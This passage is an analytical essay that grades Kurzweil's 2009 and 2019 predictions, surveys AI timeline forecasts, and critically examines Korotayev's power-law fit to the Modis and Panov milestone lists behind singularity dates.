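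Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", and that even 30% was much better than chance. When a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he admitted that it was a subjective impression, because predictions so varied and ambiguous have no clear base rate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in how to judge such forecasts. Without a comparison group, the percentages can't show whether Kurzweil did better than other well-informed people would have in 1999.

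### Hits, misses and late arrivals

Kurzweil was clearly right about **portable computers**. When most computers were desktops, he predicted that people would mainly use portable ones by 2009. In the third quarter of 2008, manufacturers sold 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops worldwide, the first time laptops had led. By 2009 laptops made up about 60% of sales.

**A trillion calculations per second for $1,000** was also roughly on time for 2009. Kurzweil counts about $500 for a graphics card that peaked at 0.9 trillion and another $500 for the rest of the machine. A graphics card's peak speed overstates the computer's performance, because most programs can't use it. But the figure is specific, and his 2005 formula gives a similar value, about 0.6 trillion.

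**A supercomputer with the capacity of a human brain**, which Kurzweil put at 20 million billion calculations per second, came about three years late. In 2009 IBM's Roadrunner ran at a little over one million billion. Kurzweil called the prediction essentially correct because IBM was already building Sequoia, a machine of the required speed that was due to start work in 2012. That was too late even for Armstrong's two-year grace period. Computing power was growing so fast, though, that a twentyfold shortfall meant a delay of only a few years.

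**Translating telephones** took longer. Kurzweil expected people to use them commonly, for many pairs of languages, by 2009. He marked this essentially correct too, citing phone apps such as Jibbigo, which had launched in October 2009 with one pair, Spanish and English. A commenter looking back from 2020 thought translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation only in the previous few years, which would make the forecast right about the technology but nearly a decade early.

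The prediction of **intelligent roads** was clearly wrong. Kurzweil expected drivers on long journeys to let the car's computer lock on to sensors in the highway and then sit back. In 2010 he marked this wrong, "about ten years off". Ten years later, such sensors were still not in general use on highways, and the self-driving cars that companies were testing carried their own sensors.

### Computing compared with other fields

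Kurzweil did best on the speed and price of computers. He marked four of his 26 predictions about computers in 2009 as only partially correct, and those four were about dictation software, spoken interfaces, a new kind of loudspeaker and nanotechnology.

His hardware forecasts for 2019 were less successful. He expected about $6,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second, the capacity he had assigned to one brain. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple iMac Pro, whose fastest version cost over $10,000 and reached 11 trillion, less than a thousandth of the target. The iMac is a poor comparison because one of the graphics cards on Kurzweil's 2010 list already delivered 2 trillion for about $500. Twelve of them would have outperformed the iMac for $6,000, but still fallen short of his target by a factor of about 800. His 2005 formula gives only a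 sixth of the target for 2019, so his 1999 forecast was more optimistic than his later curve.

Besides expecting nanotube circuits too soon, Kurzweil was wrong about where people would keep their computers. In 1999 he expected them to be largely invisible by 2019, hidden in walls, furniture, clothing and bodies. Marcott recalls in *Prediction* that Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that computers would "disappear" by 2010, nine years sooner than in his similar 1999 forecast. People instead kept buying phones and laptops that they could see and hold.

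In nanotechnology, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom, with onboard computers. He gave himself partial credit because scientists could place individual atoms and chips had features about 30 nanometres wide, though neither is an autonomous machine. He then moved full-scale nanoengineering to the middle or late 2020s. In medicine, he wrote in 2010 that drugs based on RNA interference, which switches genes off, would reach patients within a decade. That was a good forecast, since American regulators approved the first one in 2018. But one new class of drug falls far short of the transformation of medicine he expected.

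The commenter from 2020 divided the predictions differently. He thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done well on software, including speech recognition and the wide use of neural networks, which few people would have expected in 1999. The late arrival of translation fits this view. But the grades for 2019 don't follow a neat division by subject. Another reader looked for groups of predictions whose grades rose and fell together, and the strongest pattern accounted for only 14% of the variation.

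Predictions about daily life also depend on what people want. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019. Graders marked this false, but it came true for a time in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. The technology had already existed for years. A grader a year later would have given him a higher score because of the pandemic, which had nothing to do with accelerating returns.

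### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open. In 2010 he described it as a machine passing the Turing test. He later described it as human-level AI, which is a broader claim because a machine could hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to do many kinds of human work.

Kurzweil has a bet with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, on the narrower prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. By Kurzweil's account, they put up $20,000 in 2002, and the money plus interest will go to a foundation of the winner's choice. They negotiated detailed rules for the test, so a chatbot that fools people in casual conversation won't settle the bet.

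Kurzweil has said that he would still consider his vision essentially correct if he narrowly lost the bet. In a film he made, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that Kapor's position implies Kurzweil is wrong by centuries. Four years is a small error for a forecast made 27 years ahead. But this defence compares Kurzweil's forecast with the most sceptical alternative, and it leaves open how late a machine could pass before he would count the forecast as wrong.

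Other forecasters now give dates both earlier and later than his. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To meet the weaker standard, a single system must pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn a difficult video game. The requirements for the stronger standard include a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, programming tasks and the assembly of a model car.

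*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. These dates are some twenty years later than those on Metaculus, partly because the definitions differ. Kurzweil could therefore be right about AI passing a Turing test in 2029 but decades early about human-level AI as the institute defines it.

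Recent test results favour the earlier dates. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on its standard setup, which it uses to compare companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory, which shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

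Results in mathematics are similar. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark was about 5% in July 2025. Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the problems. These results are impressive, but they are on well-defined tasks with checkable answers, while the institute's definition covers whole occupations.

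AI has also advanced differently from how Kurzweil described. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and in 2010 he cited the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a human-scale neocortex by 2018 but did not do so. The language models behind today's forecasts learned mainly from enormous collections of text. If a machine passes the test in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong in much of his reasoning about software.

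### From gadgets to 2045

Even if most of the predictions for 2009 came true, that would do little to support a singularity in 2045, because people who reject the singularity could have made most of the same predictions. Someone who shared Modis's view that computing would soon level off could still have forecast laptops, wireless internet and faster graphics cards for 2009. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend. If chips improve on schedule, a dozen forecasts about faster, smaller and cheaper devices may all come true, so they should count as closer to one success than twelve.

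Kurzweil was often roughly right about how much computing people could buy, but his predictions about how they would use it were much less reliable. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 depends on both kinds of prediction, so his record gives some support to its assumptions about computing power but counts against its assumptions about the effects on society.

The share of predictions that graders accepted as true or mostly true fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019. The statements and graders differed, so this is not a clean measure of how Kurzweil's accuracy declines as he predicts further ahead, but his 2045 date for the singularity was forty years away when he published it. Armstrong considered two ways Kurzweil might be right about events but wrong about timing. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, most of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029, and the singularity would move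 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039, and the singularity forecast, made in 2005, would move to 2085. Armstrong doubts that the errors will be so regular and expects some predictions to prove right, some premature and some simply wrong.

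## How the lists of milestones were made

Kurzweil claims that the acceleration began with life itself. Predictions about laptops and translating telephones can't test that claim, so he supports it with charts of milestones that go back billions of years. Whoever draws such a chart has to decide which events count, when they happened and which to combine into a single milestone.

### Kurzweil's countdown charts

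A "Countdown to Singularity" chart has one point for each milestone except the latest. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone occurred. The vertical axis shows the time from that milestone to the next, which is not yet known for the latest one. If the intervals keep getting shorter, the points get lower as they approach the present.

inspired12, in *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)*, a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the data for one version. It begins with life, 3.7 billion years ago. Cells with nuclei and multicellular organisms follow at 1.3 billion, so the first point has a height of 2.4 billion years. The Cambrian explosion, in which the main animal body plans appeared, comes at 550 million, which gives the second point a height of 750 million years. Reptiles, mammals, primates and apes come next. For each of these seven milestones, the wait for the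 next one is between 40% and 80% of the time left before the present. Because this share stays within such narrow limits, the points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Kurzweil printed an early chart of this kind in his 2001 essay without naming a source. His 2005 book has one version with two logarithmic axes and another with a linear time axis, which squeezes everything since the first apes into the last 1% of the width. Korotayev found the origin of these data "entirely obscure" and chose a different chart for his analysis. A page on the book's website, *Countdown to Singularity*, does list scientific papers, beginning with studies of the earliest traces of life. Such papers can support the dates of events but not the choice of which events to include.

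Kurzweil's third chart depends less on one person's choices, because it pools 15 lists. They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", timelines from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and lecture notes by a biochemist. Each list has between 12 and 47 events. Their dates often disagree. *Homo sapiens* appears 1.7 million years ago on one list and 100,000 years ago on others, and dates for the invention of writing range from 40,000 to 4,000 years ago. Some lists also count the present day as an event. On the *Britannica* list, the milestone after the arrival of modern humans is "Present", 99,999 years later.

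Two of the 15 lists are by Modis, who compiled one of them from most of the others, so the lists are not independent opinions. Kurzweil's fourth chart shows only this compilation, under the name "canonical milestones", and it is the list Korotayev analysed.

### Modis's canonical milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis used the spacing of milestones to measure how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. Kurzweil used a shorter version that Modis published in *The Futurist* in 2003. Modis's sources included books on astronomy and human origins, the timelines already mentioned, and a private letter from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer.

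Modis described the procedure again in 2012. He pooled all 302 events and sorted them into time intervals that get shorter towards the present. Where events from several lists bunched together, he treated the bunch as one canonical milestone, generally used the average date, and took the width of the bunch as the uncertainty. He measured all dates back from the year 2000. The procedure produced 28 milestones, or 27 in Kurzweil's version, which leaves out the Big Bang.

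Many of the milestones therefore combine several events. Number 26 in Kurzweil's version, dated 50 years before 2000, combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Number 22 combines the invention of zero and decimals, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. Number 5 spans more than 200 million years, from the Cambrian explosion to the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles.

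Grouping events into a single milestone changes the gaps between milestones. Modis's milestone of 1950 comes 45 years before the next one, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. If he had counted the transistor (1947), the structure of DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) separately, the gaps between them would have been six and four years, and the calculated rate of change around 1950 would have been roughly ten times higher.

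Averaging can also produce a date on which nothing in the entry happened. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, but Modis dates the entry to 54.6 million years ago because he averaged the date of the impact with those of other events, such as the appearance of the first primates. Averaging also produces dates that look precise, such as "4,907 years ago". Korotayev suspects that Modis calculated some of these dates before 2000 and never adjusted them to the new "present".

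Korotayev also thinks the 2003 article contains a misprint, because it dates agriculture to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000. He swaps the two dates, which fits the archaeology better. But Modis repeated the early date in 2012, and it may come from Sagan's calendar, which puts agriculture at 19,000 years ago. The swap doesn't change any fitted curve, because only the dates enter the calculation.

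Modis is frank about the weaknesses of his data. He later counted fifteen timelines, only twelve of them independent. Boyer's had no dates, so Modis supplied them, and another timeline consisted of Modis's own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates for the whole period, while specialists' lists covered the periods they studied. One list on human origins, for instance, has 14 entries, all of them species from the last 4.4 million years.

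### The assumption of equal importance

To get from dates to complexity, Modis assumes that a milestone is more important if it brings more change or if a longer calm follows it:

importance = change introduced × time to the next milestone.

He then assumes that all the milestones are about equally important. If I is their common importance and Δt the time to the next milestone, each one brings a change of

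ΔC = I/Δt.

Change is thus proportional to one divided by the gap, which is the quantity Korotayev calls the macrodevelopment rate.

The Industrial Revolution came 125 years before the next milestone and the DNA-to-Sputnik group 45 years before, so by this formula the later group brought 2.8 times as much change. The origin of life came two billion years before the next milestone, so by the same formula it brought roughly 44 million times less change than the DNA-to-Sputnik group. Modis derives these ratios from dates alone, without measuring complexity. A biologist who considers the origin of life the greatest change on the list would have to reject the assumption that all the milestones are equally important.

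Modis fitted two curves to the results. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that he used each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. With an exponential curve, each new milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so the gaps shrink by the same factor. Modis calculated that the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would come every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. A curve that is exponential in the number of milestones therefore has a singularity when plotted against calendar time.

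Modis's other curve is the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve. It peaks in the mid-1990s and puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. He prefers this curve but admits that it fits only a little better. In 2012 he defended his preference mainly by pointing out that there was no obvious candidate for the milestone that the first curve had put in 2009.

Modis (2025), *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a shorter list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. The latest is AI, which he considers about as important as the internet. It came too late for the exponential forecast of 2009 but at least eight years too early for the logistic forecast of 2033. He again fits a bell-shaped curve, which now peaks around the present, and forecasts the next comparable milestone for around 2050–2052. In Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*,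 he writes that the slowdown "may soon begin". Revising the list moved the peak by about thirty years, so his method can't yet date a turning point reliably.

### Panov's biospheric revolutions

The physicist Alexander Panov of Moscow State University compiled a similar list without knowing about Modis's. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) treats the evolution of life and the history of civilisation as one process, interrupted by "biospheric revolutions". He chose these revolutions using criteria proposed by the Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan and standard divisions of prehistory and history. He says there is no exact method for choosing them and offers his list as a hypothesis.

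The English version lists 19 revolutions, from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. A Russian version from the same year adds a twentieth, the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Panov thinks one could move any date by up to 30% of its distance from the present without harming the analysis.

He found that the phases between revolutions get shorter by a roughly constant factor. His formula for the date of revolution number n is

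tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ.

Here T is the length of the whole process, α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the last, and t* is the date at which the phases shrink to zero length. The best fit gives α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

A geometric series shows how endlessly many phases can end on a finite date. Panov's first phase lasted 2.5 billion years, from the origin of life to the "oxygen crisis", when microbes filled the air with a gas that was poisonous to most existing life. Dividing by 2.67 again and again gives about 940 million, 350 million and 130 million years for the next three phases. Panov's own dates give 930 million, 335 million and 169 million. If the first phase has length a, all the phases together last

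a + a/α + a/α² + … = a/(1 − 1/α).

If the first phase, a, lasts 2.5 billion years, all the phases together last 4.0 billion. Each phase takes up about 63% of the time that remains, so infinitely many phases fit into a finite time. Life began about four billion years ago, so the series ends close to the present.

A sum in billions of years can't identify a particular year, however, so the exact date depends on recent phases. After a phase of length a, all later phases together last a/(α − 1). The phase from 1830 to 1950 lasted 120 years, which leaves 72 more and puts the end in 2022. The same calculation gives 2028 from the phase between 1500 and 1830 and 2099 from the one between 500 and 1500. All three dates lie outside Panov's margin of error. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the Russian version of the list and obtained 2027.

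The dates differ because 2.67 is only an average. By Panov's own dates, some phases are shorter than the one before by a factor of only 1.1, and one is shorter by a factor of about 7. Panov points to earlier estimates that agree with his average. The economist Graeme Snooks had proposed a factor of 3, and Sergey Kapitza had proposed 2.5 to 3 for human evolution. But Panov took some of his historical periods from Kapitza, so those two estimates are not fully independent.

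Panov says that his formula describes a pattern without explaining it, and he warns against using it for serious predictions of the far future. He does extend it backwards, as a hypothesis, to estimate how long chemistry took to produce life, and gets between five and seven billion years. But he cites evidence that this stage lasted less than 0.2 billion years on Earth. To reconcile the two, he suggests that the chemistry began on older planets and that life came to Earth from space. A simpler explanation is that the pattern doesn't hold outside the period he fitted. Unless life did come from elsewhere, the formula overestimates the length of this stage by a factor of more than 25.

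### How far the two lists agree

The table compares Kurzweil's version of Modis's list with Panov's, using the dates from Panov's English paper.

| | Modis and Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 27 | 20 (19 in English) |
| Sources in common | None, by Korotayev's count | None, by Korotayev's count |
| First event | First stars, 10 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion |
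| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion |
| Oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 billion years ago | 1.5 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million years ago | 570 million |
| First flowering plants | 139 million years ago | Not listed |
| End of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million years ago | 66 million |
| Use of fire | 325,000 years ago | 700,000 |
| Around 1950 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Sputnik | Information revolution |
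| Events from 400 million to 150,000 years ago | 10 | 7 |

Korotayev finds that only one event, the origin of life, appears on both lists with roughly the same name and date. Both lists also have a milestone in 1950, but under different names. The lists have little in common for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Modis includes the first orangutan and the splitting of human DNA types, while Panov includes the start of the Mesozoic era and two stages in stone toolmaking.

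Modis and Panov both told Korotayev that they had not known of each other's work, and Panov first read Modis's paper in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis used only works in English, whereas 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works. The claim that they shared no sources applies only to Panov's Russian paper, because the English one adds articles from the *Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted.

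This rules out copying, but the two compilers could still have learned the same conventions from different books. Geologists everywhere divide the past into the same eras, and both compilers included the invention of printing and the rise of the first states, as almost any general history would. Although the lists were compiled separately, they are much less independent as judgements about what is important.

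*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) nevertheless fits the same model to both lists and treats them as records of the same phenomena, with slight variations. But for much of the period since the first land animals, the two lists contain largely different events. Their dates are similarly spaced, and any agreement between the fitted curves must come from that spacing. The spacing could reflect a real rhythm in evolution and history, or a habit of choosing fewer events the further back one looks.

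## Korotayev's re-analysis, step by step

Korotayev uses only the dates from the two lists. He calculates rates of change from the gaps between milestones, fits a curve to the rates and finds the year in which the curve becomes infinite. He published the analysis in 2018 and revised it for a Springer volume as *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2020). The 2025 version is a reissue of the same study.

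### From gaps to a rate

Korotayev calculates the macrodevelopment rate, in milestones per year, by dividing 1 by the number of years from each milestone to the next. The Modis–Kurzweil list, for example, dates the Industrial Revolution to 1775 and the next milestone, a group that includes modern physics, radio and the automobile, to 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the rate for 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year.

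He credits this step to Panov, who showed a chart of such rates at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003. The chart is a mirror image of Kurzweil's countdown chart, with points that climb towards the present instead of falling. The step adds no information, but it is easier to compare the formula for a hyperbola with a rate that climbs towards infinity than with a wait that shrinks towards zero.

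Korotayev assigns each rate to the milestone at the start of the wait. The latest milestone on a list has no rate yet, so the 27 milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list give 26 rates, and Panov's 20 give 19. On both lists the last rate is for 1950, and Korotayev uses the milestones of the 1990s only to measure the wait after 1950. Where Panov gives a range of dates, Korotayev uses the midpoint.

### The search for the singularity date

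The next step is to measure time backwards from the singularity date t*, which is still unknown. The number of years left at time t is x = t* − t. Korotayev then fits a power law,

y = C/x^β,

where y is the macrodevelopment rate and C and β are constants. On a chart with two logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −β. For any trial value of t*, the method of least squares finds the line that passes closest to the points. Korotayev chooses the t* that gives the best fit.

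| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Rates fitted | 26 | 19 |
| Singularity date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Written out, the two results are

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 and y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01.

The best-fitting t* fits only slightly better than other dates, because the choice of t* matters only for the most recent points. Repeating the fit on the Modis–Kurzweil dates with t* set to 2010, 2029 and 2045 changes R² only in the fourth decimal place.

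The same recalculation reproduces Korotayev's 0.9989 if R² is calculated from the logarithms of the rates. Measured this way, a typical point on either list is about 20% off the curve, while the rates vary by a factor of about 60 million on Panov's list and 130 million on the other. Any two lists with this much scatter over this range would have similar R² values, though Korotayev is impressed by how close these two are.

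### Three milestones compared with the formula

Korotayev treats the exponent 1.003 as equal to 1 and uses the simpler formula y = 2.054/(2029 − t). The table applies it to three milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list.

| Milestone | Time to next milestone | Listed rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells with nuclei, 2 billion years ago | 1 billion years | 1.00 per billion years | 1.03 per billion years |
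| First stone tools, 2.2 million years ago | 1.645 million years | 0.61 per million years | 0.93 per million years |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 years | 0.80 per century | 0.81 per century |

The formula is right to within 3% for the oldest and the most recent of these, although one rate is about eight million times the other. Of all 26 rates, it fits the one for the stone tools worst. It puts the next milestone about 1.1 million years after them, but the gap on the list is more than 1.6 million years.

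Korotayev also checks the formula more roughly by rounding its constant to 2. It then gives one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around 29 CE and one per billion years two billion years ago. Whenever the time left before the singularity falls to a tenth, the rate rises tenfold. He says this pattern makes perfect sense.

### Why an exponent near 1 means a hyperbola

In a power law, the exponent β determines how steeply the rate rises as the remaining time shrinks. If β were 2, halving the remaining time would quadruple the rate, and if β were 0.5, it would raise the rate by only about 41%. When β is 1, halving the remaining time doubles the rate, which is simple hyperbolic growth.

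The growth equation dy/dt = ky^φ gives the same result. A power law with exponent β solves this equation when φ = 1 + 1/β. Korotayev's exponents correspond to φ = 1.997 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.990 for Panov's. Both are almost exactly 2, the value for a simple hyperbola.

An exponent of 1 also makes each wait a constant share of the time left before t*. Under the fitted formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list, that share barely changes over ten billion years, from 52% for the wait after the first stars to 49% for the wait after 1950.

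An exponential curve can't behave like this, which is why Korotayev's exponential fit to the same 26 rates has an R² of only 0.2755. The fitted curve doubles roughly every 700 million years and reaches only one milestone every 140,000 years by the present. The listed rate for 1950 is one every 45 years, about 3,000 times higher.

A faster exponential errs in the other direction, making past rates far too low. The hyperbola gives a rate of one milestone every 14 years for 2000. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress had recently been doubling every ten years. If it had doubled that fast since 1800, the rate in 1800 would have been one milestone every 15 million years. No constant doubling time can fit both modern history and the history of life. The hyperbola can fit both because its doubling time shrinks, from 100 years in 1829 to about 14 years in 2000.

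Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil is wrong to call the acceleration on his charts exponential. He finds the mistake puzzling because *The Singularity Is Near* explains mathematical singularities with a graph of y = 1/x, five pages after a countdown chart. The curve that fits the canonical milestones is almost the same function, with 2 in place of 1.

This criticism is correct for data that stretch back billions of years. It does less damage to Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which he calculated from the price of computing and not from the milestones. Korotayev also points out that his fitted date of 2029 is the same as one of Kurzweil's recent forecasts. But as Korotayev explains in a footnote, that forecast was about people becoming immortal, so it can't confirm a date calculated from the spacing of milestones.

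Some researchers still describe the long-run trend as exponential. Harper (2020) reports in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the Springer volume, that the economist Graeme Snooks argues for this view in that volume. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of horizontal axis, since growth that is exponential in the number of phases, like Modis's first curve, is hyperbolic in calendar time.

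### What the constant C measures

In the main part of his paper, Korotayev treats C as a number that comes out of the fit. A short calculation, which is not in his paper, gives it a meaning. Suppose that x years are left at one milestone and that by the next milestone the remaining time has shrunk to x/α. The wait between them is

x − x/α = x(α − 1)/α.

The rate is one divided by the wait, or

y = [α/(α − 1)]/x.

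Comparing this with y = C/x gives

C = α/(α − 1).

If C is 2, α is also 2, so each milestone halves the time left. The recent entries on the Modis–Kurzweil list roughly fit this pattern. With t* at 2029, there were 254 years left at the Industrial Revolution, 129 at the 1900 milestone, 79 at the 1950 milestone and 34 at the 1995 milestone. If the halving had continued exactly, the next three milestones would have come in 2012, 2020 and 2024, with infinitely many more before 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect this, because he thinks a slowdown has already begun.

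For Panov's list, a C of 1.886 corresponds to an α of about 2.1, but Panov's own estimate of α is 2.67. Most of the difference comes from the exponent of 1.01. Raising four billion to the power 1.01 instead of 1 makes the result 25% larger, and a higher C compensates for this in the fit. Refitting the curve to the same dates with the exponent fixed at 1 lowers C to about 1.67 and raises α to 2.5, much closer to Panov's figure. Korotayev drops the exponent but keeps C at 1.9, so his simplified formula for Panov's list gives rates about 14% too high on average.

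The same adjustment barely changes C for the Modis–Kurzweil list, lowering it from 2.05 to 1.97. The constants for the two lists therefore differ more than Korotayev's figures of 2.1 and 1.9 do. With each milestone, the time left until the singularity falls to about 49% of its previous length on the Modis–Kurzweil list and about 40% on Panov's.

That difference reflects how finely each compiler divided history. Adding a milestone in the middle of every gap would roughly double all the rates, and so raise C, without changing the shape of the curve or its singularity date. Korotayev's appendix gives an example, a list of technological transitions compiled by his colleague Leonid Grinin. It includes secondary transitions, and for the period since agriculture began it has almost twice as many entries as Panov's. α is close to e (2.72) for Panov's list and to the square root of e (1.65) for Grinin's.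 This is expected, because two steps on the finer list have to shorten the remaining time by the same factor as one step on the coarser list.

Korotayev notes that his equations would be especially elegant if α were exactly e, but he agrees with Panov that it is unclear whether α's closeness to e means anything. Grinin's list suggests that it doesn't. If α depends on how many events the compiler includes, a value close to e, or to 2, need not reflect a constant of nature.

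The value of C also depends on which point in the wait between milestones the rate is assigned to. In his appendix, Korotayev treats the number of milestones as a smoothly rising quantity and derives C = 1/ln α. For α = 2.67 this gives 1.02, far below the 1.886 from his fit. Part of the gap again comes from the exponent. The rest comes from assigning each rate to the start of the wait, when more time remains before the singularity. With the same α, assigning the rate to the start gives C = α/(α − 1) = 1.60, while assigning it to the midpoint gives 1.10. Korotayev mentions in a footnote that Alexey Fomin, who helped with the calculations, also found a value closer to 1 when he used the middle of each period.

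### The rate of change and the level of complexity

Phrases such as "hyperbolic growth of complexity" can give the wrong impression of what Korotayev found. The hyperbola describes how often milestones occur. To calculate the complexity they have built up, he counts each milestone as one unit, so the level of complexity, n, is simply the number of milestones so far. The macrodevelopment rate is then the speed at which n rises:

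dn/dt = C/(t* − t).

Adding up this rate over time gives

n = A − C ln(t* − t),

where A is a constant. Complexity therefore rises only with the logarithm of the remaining time. In his appendix Korotayev contrasts this with world population, where a similar hyperbola describes the number of people itself.

| | Milestones | World population until the early 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A − C ln(t* − t) | C/(t* − t) |
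| Speed at which the level rises | C/(t* − t) | C/(t* − t)² |

Both levels become infinite at t*, but they grow very differently on the way. With Panov's α of 2.67, every tenfold cut in the remaining time adds about 2.3 milestones. Between the origin of life and 1950, the remaining time fell from four billion years to 77. That is nearly eight tenfold cuts, which gives the 18 steps on his list. Between 1950 and one day before the singularity, the formula would add only ten more steps, while a population on a simple hyperbola would grow 28,000-fold. By one second before the singularity, the formula would have added 22 steps since 1950.

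The logarithm depends on counting every milestone as one unit. Modis instead gave each milestone a weight of one divided by the wait that followed it. If the waits keep halving, accumulated complexity itself grows hyperbolically under his method. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which method is right.

The distinction also makes the resemblance to population harder to explain, because the number of people follows the same type of curve as the *rate* of milestones, not the number of milestones. Korotayev argues that the resemblance is not a coincidence, relying on Fomin's finding that population grew by a similar factor between one milestone and the next.

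### What Korotayev concludes from the match

Korotayev believes he has found a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on Earth over about four billion years. His main argument is that the same simple formula fits two lists whose compilers worked separately and used different sources. Neither Modis nor Panov had tried this formula, so they can't have chosen their events to fit it. Korotayev had expected the two equations to be fairly similar but was surprised by how closely they agreed. He was impressed that the singularity dates differed by only two years, and most of all that both exponents were so close to 1.

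He reached this conclusion despite serious doubts about the data. When he first came across Modis's and Panov's calculations, he had many complaints about how they had chosen, described and dated their milestones. He says most historians would have similar doubts. He even found the countdown chart whose sources he couldn't trace somewhat more convincing than the one he analysed. He began to take the lists seriously only after fitting the hyperbola to them himself.

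The close fit is evidence against large random errors in the compilers' dates, because such errors would scatter the points more. It doesn't resolve the complaint about selection, because two compilers who both chose fewer events the further back they looked would also produce similar curves.

The equation for world population has its singularity in 2026, or 2027 when rounded. Korotayev finds it remarkable that three such different sets of data agree so closely, but he warns readers not to take the agreement too seriously, because it involves "a very high degree of coincidence".

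The later versions change little in the analysis. The abstract of the 2020 chapter gives the same singularity dates as the 2018 paper, and the 2025 reissue has the same parameters and R² values. Korotayev wrote in 2018 that he had looked for the best *hyperbolic* curve, but in 2025 he calls it a *power-law* curve, which is more accurate because the exponent was free to differ from 1. The reissue also has a longer appendix, which adds direct comparisons between the milestone rates and world population.

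He did not add any milestones from after the 1990s, so the 2025 version contains no new test of the curve. The formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list reaches its singularity only four years after that version.

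## Whether the milestone curve is an artefact

Korotayev's case depends on three results that the two lists share: an R² near 1, an exponent near 1 and almost the same singularity date. Nearly any list whose events spread from billions of years ago to the recent past without enormous gaps would give a similar R² and exponent. The singularity date depends on a few modern entries.

### Both axes come from the same dates

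On Korotayev's chart, the remaining time x and the rate y both come from a single column of dates, whereas most scatter plots compare separate measurements, such as people's heights and weights. The wait that determines y is also part of x, so x and y can't vary independently.

If a fraction r of the remaining time is left when the next milestone arrives, the wait is x(1 − r), so

xy = 1/(1 − r).

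A perfect hyperbola requires xy to be constant, but the fit stays close even if r varies widely. If r lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, xy stays between about 1.1 and 10. Meanwhile, x falls from ten billion years to 79 on the Modis–Kurzweil list, a factor of more than 100 million. On logarithmic axes, the points therefore lie in a band one power of ten high, along a line of slope −1 that spans eight powers of ten. The actual points fill less than half that band. With t* at 2029, r ranges from 0.25 after the first stone tools to 0.66 after the first mammals, so xy ranges from 1.3 to 3.0.

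An invented list shows how little the events themselves matter. The first 16 decimals of π, taken in pairs, are 14, 15, 92, 65, 35, 89, 79 and 32. Treating each pair as a percentage of the way from 100 years to ten billion years on a logarithmic scale gives eight "milestones".

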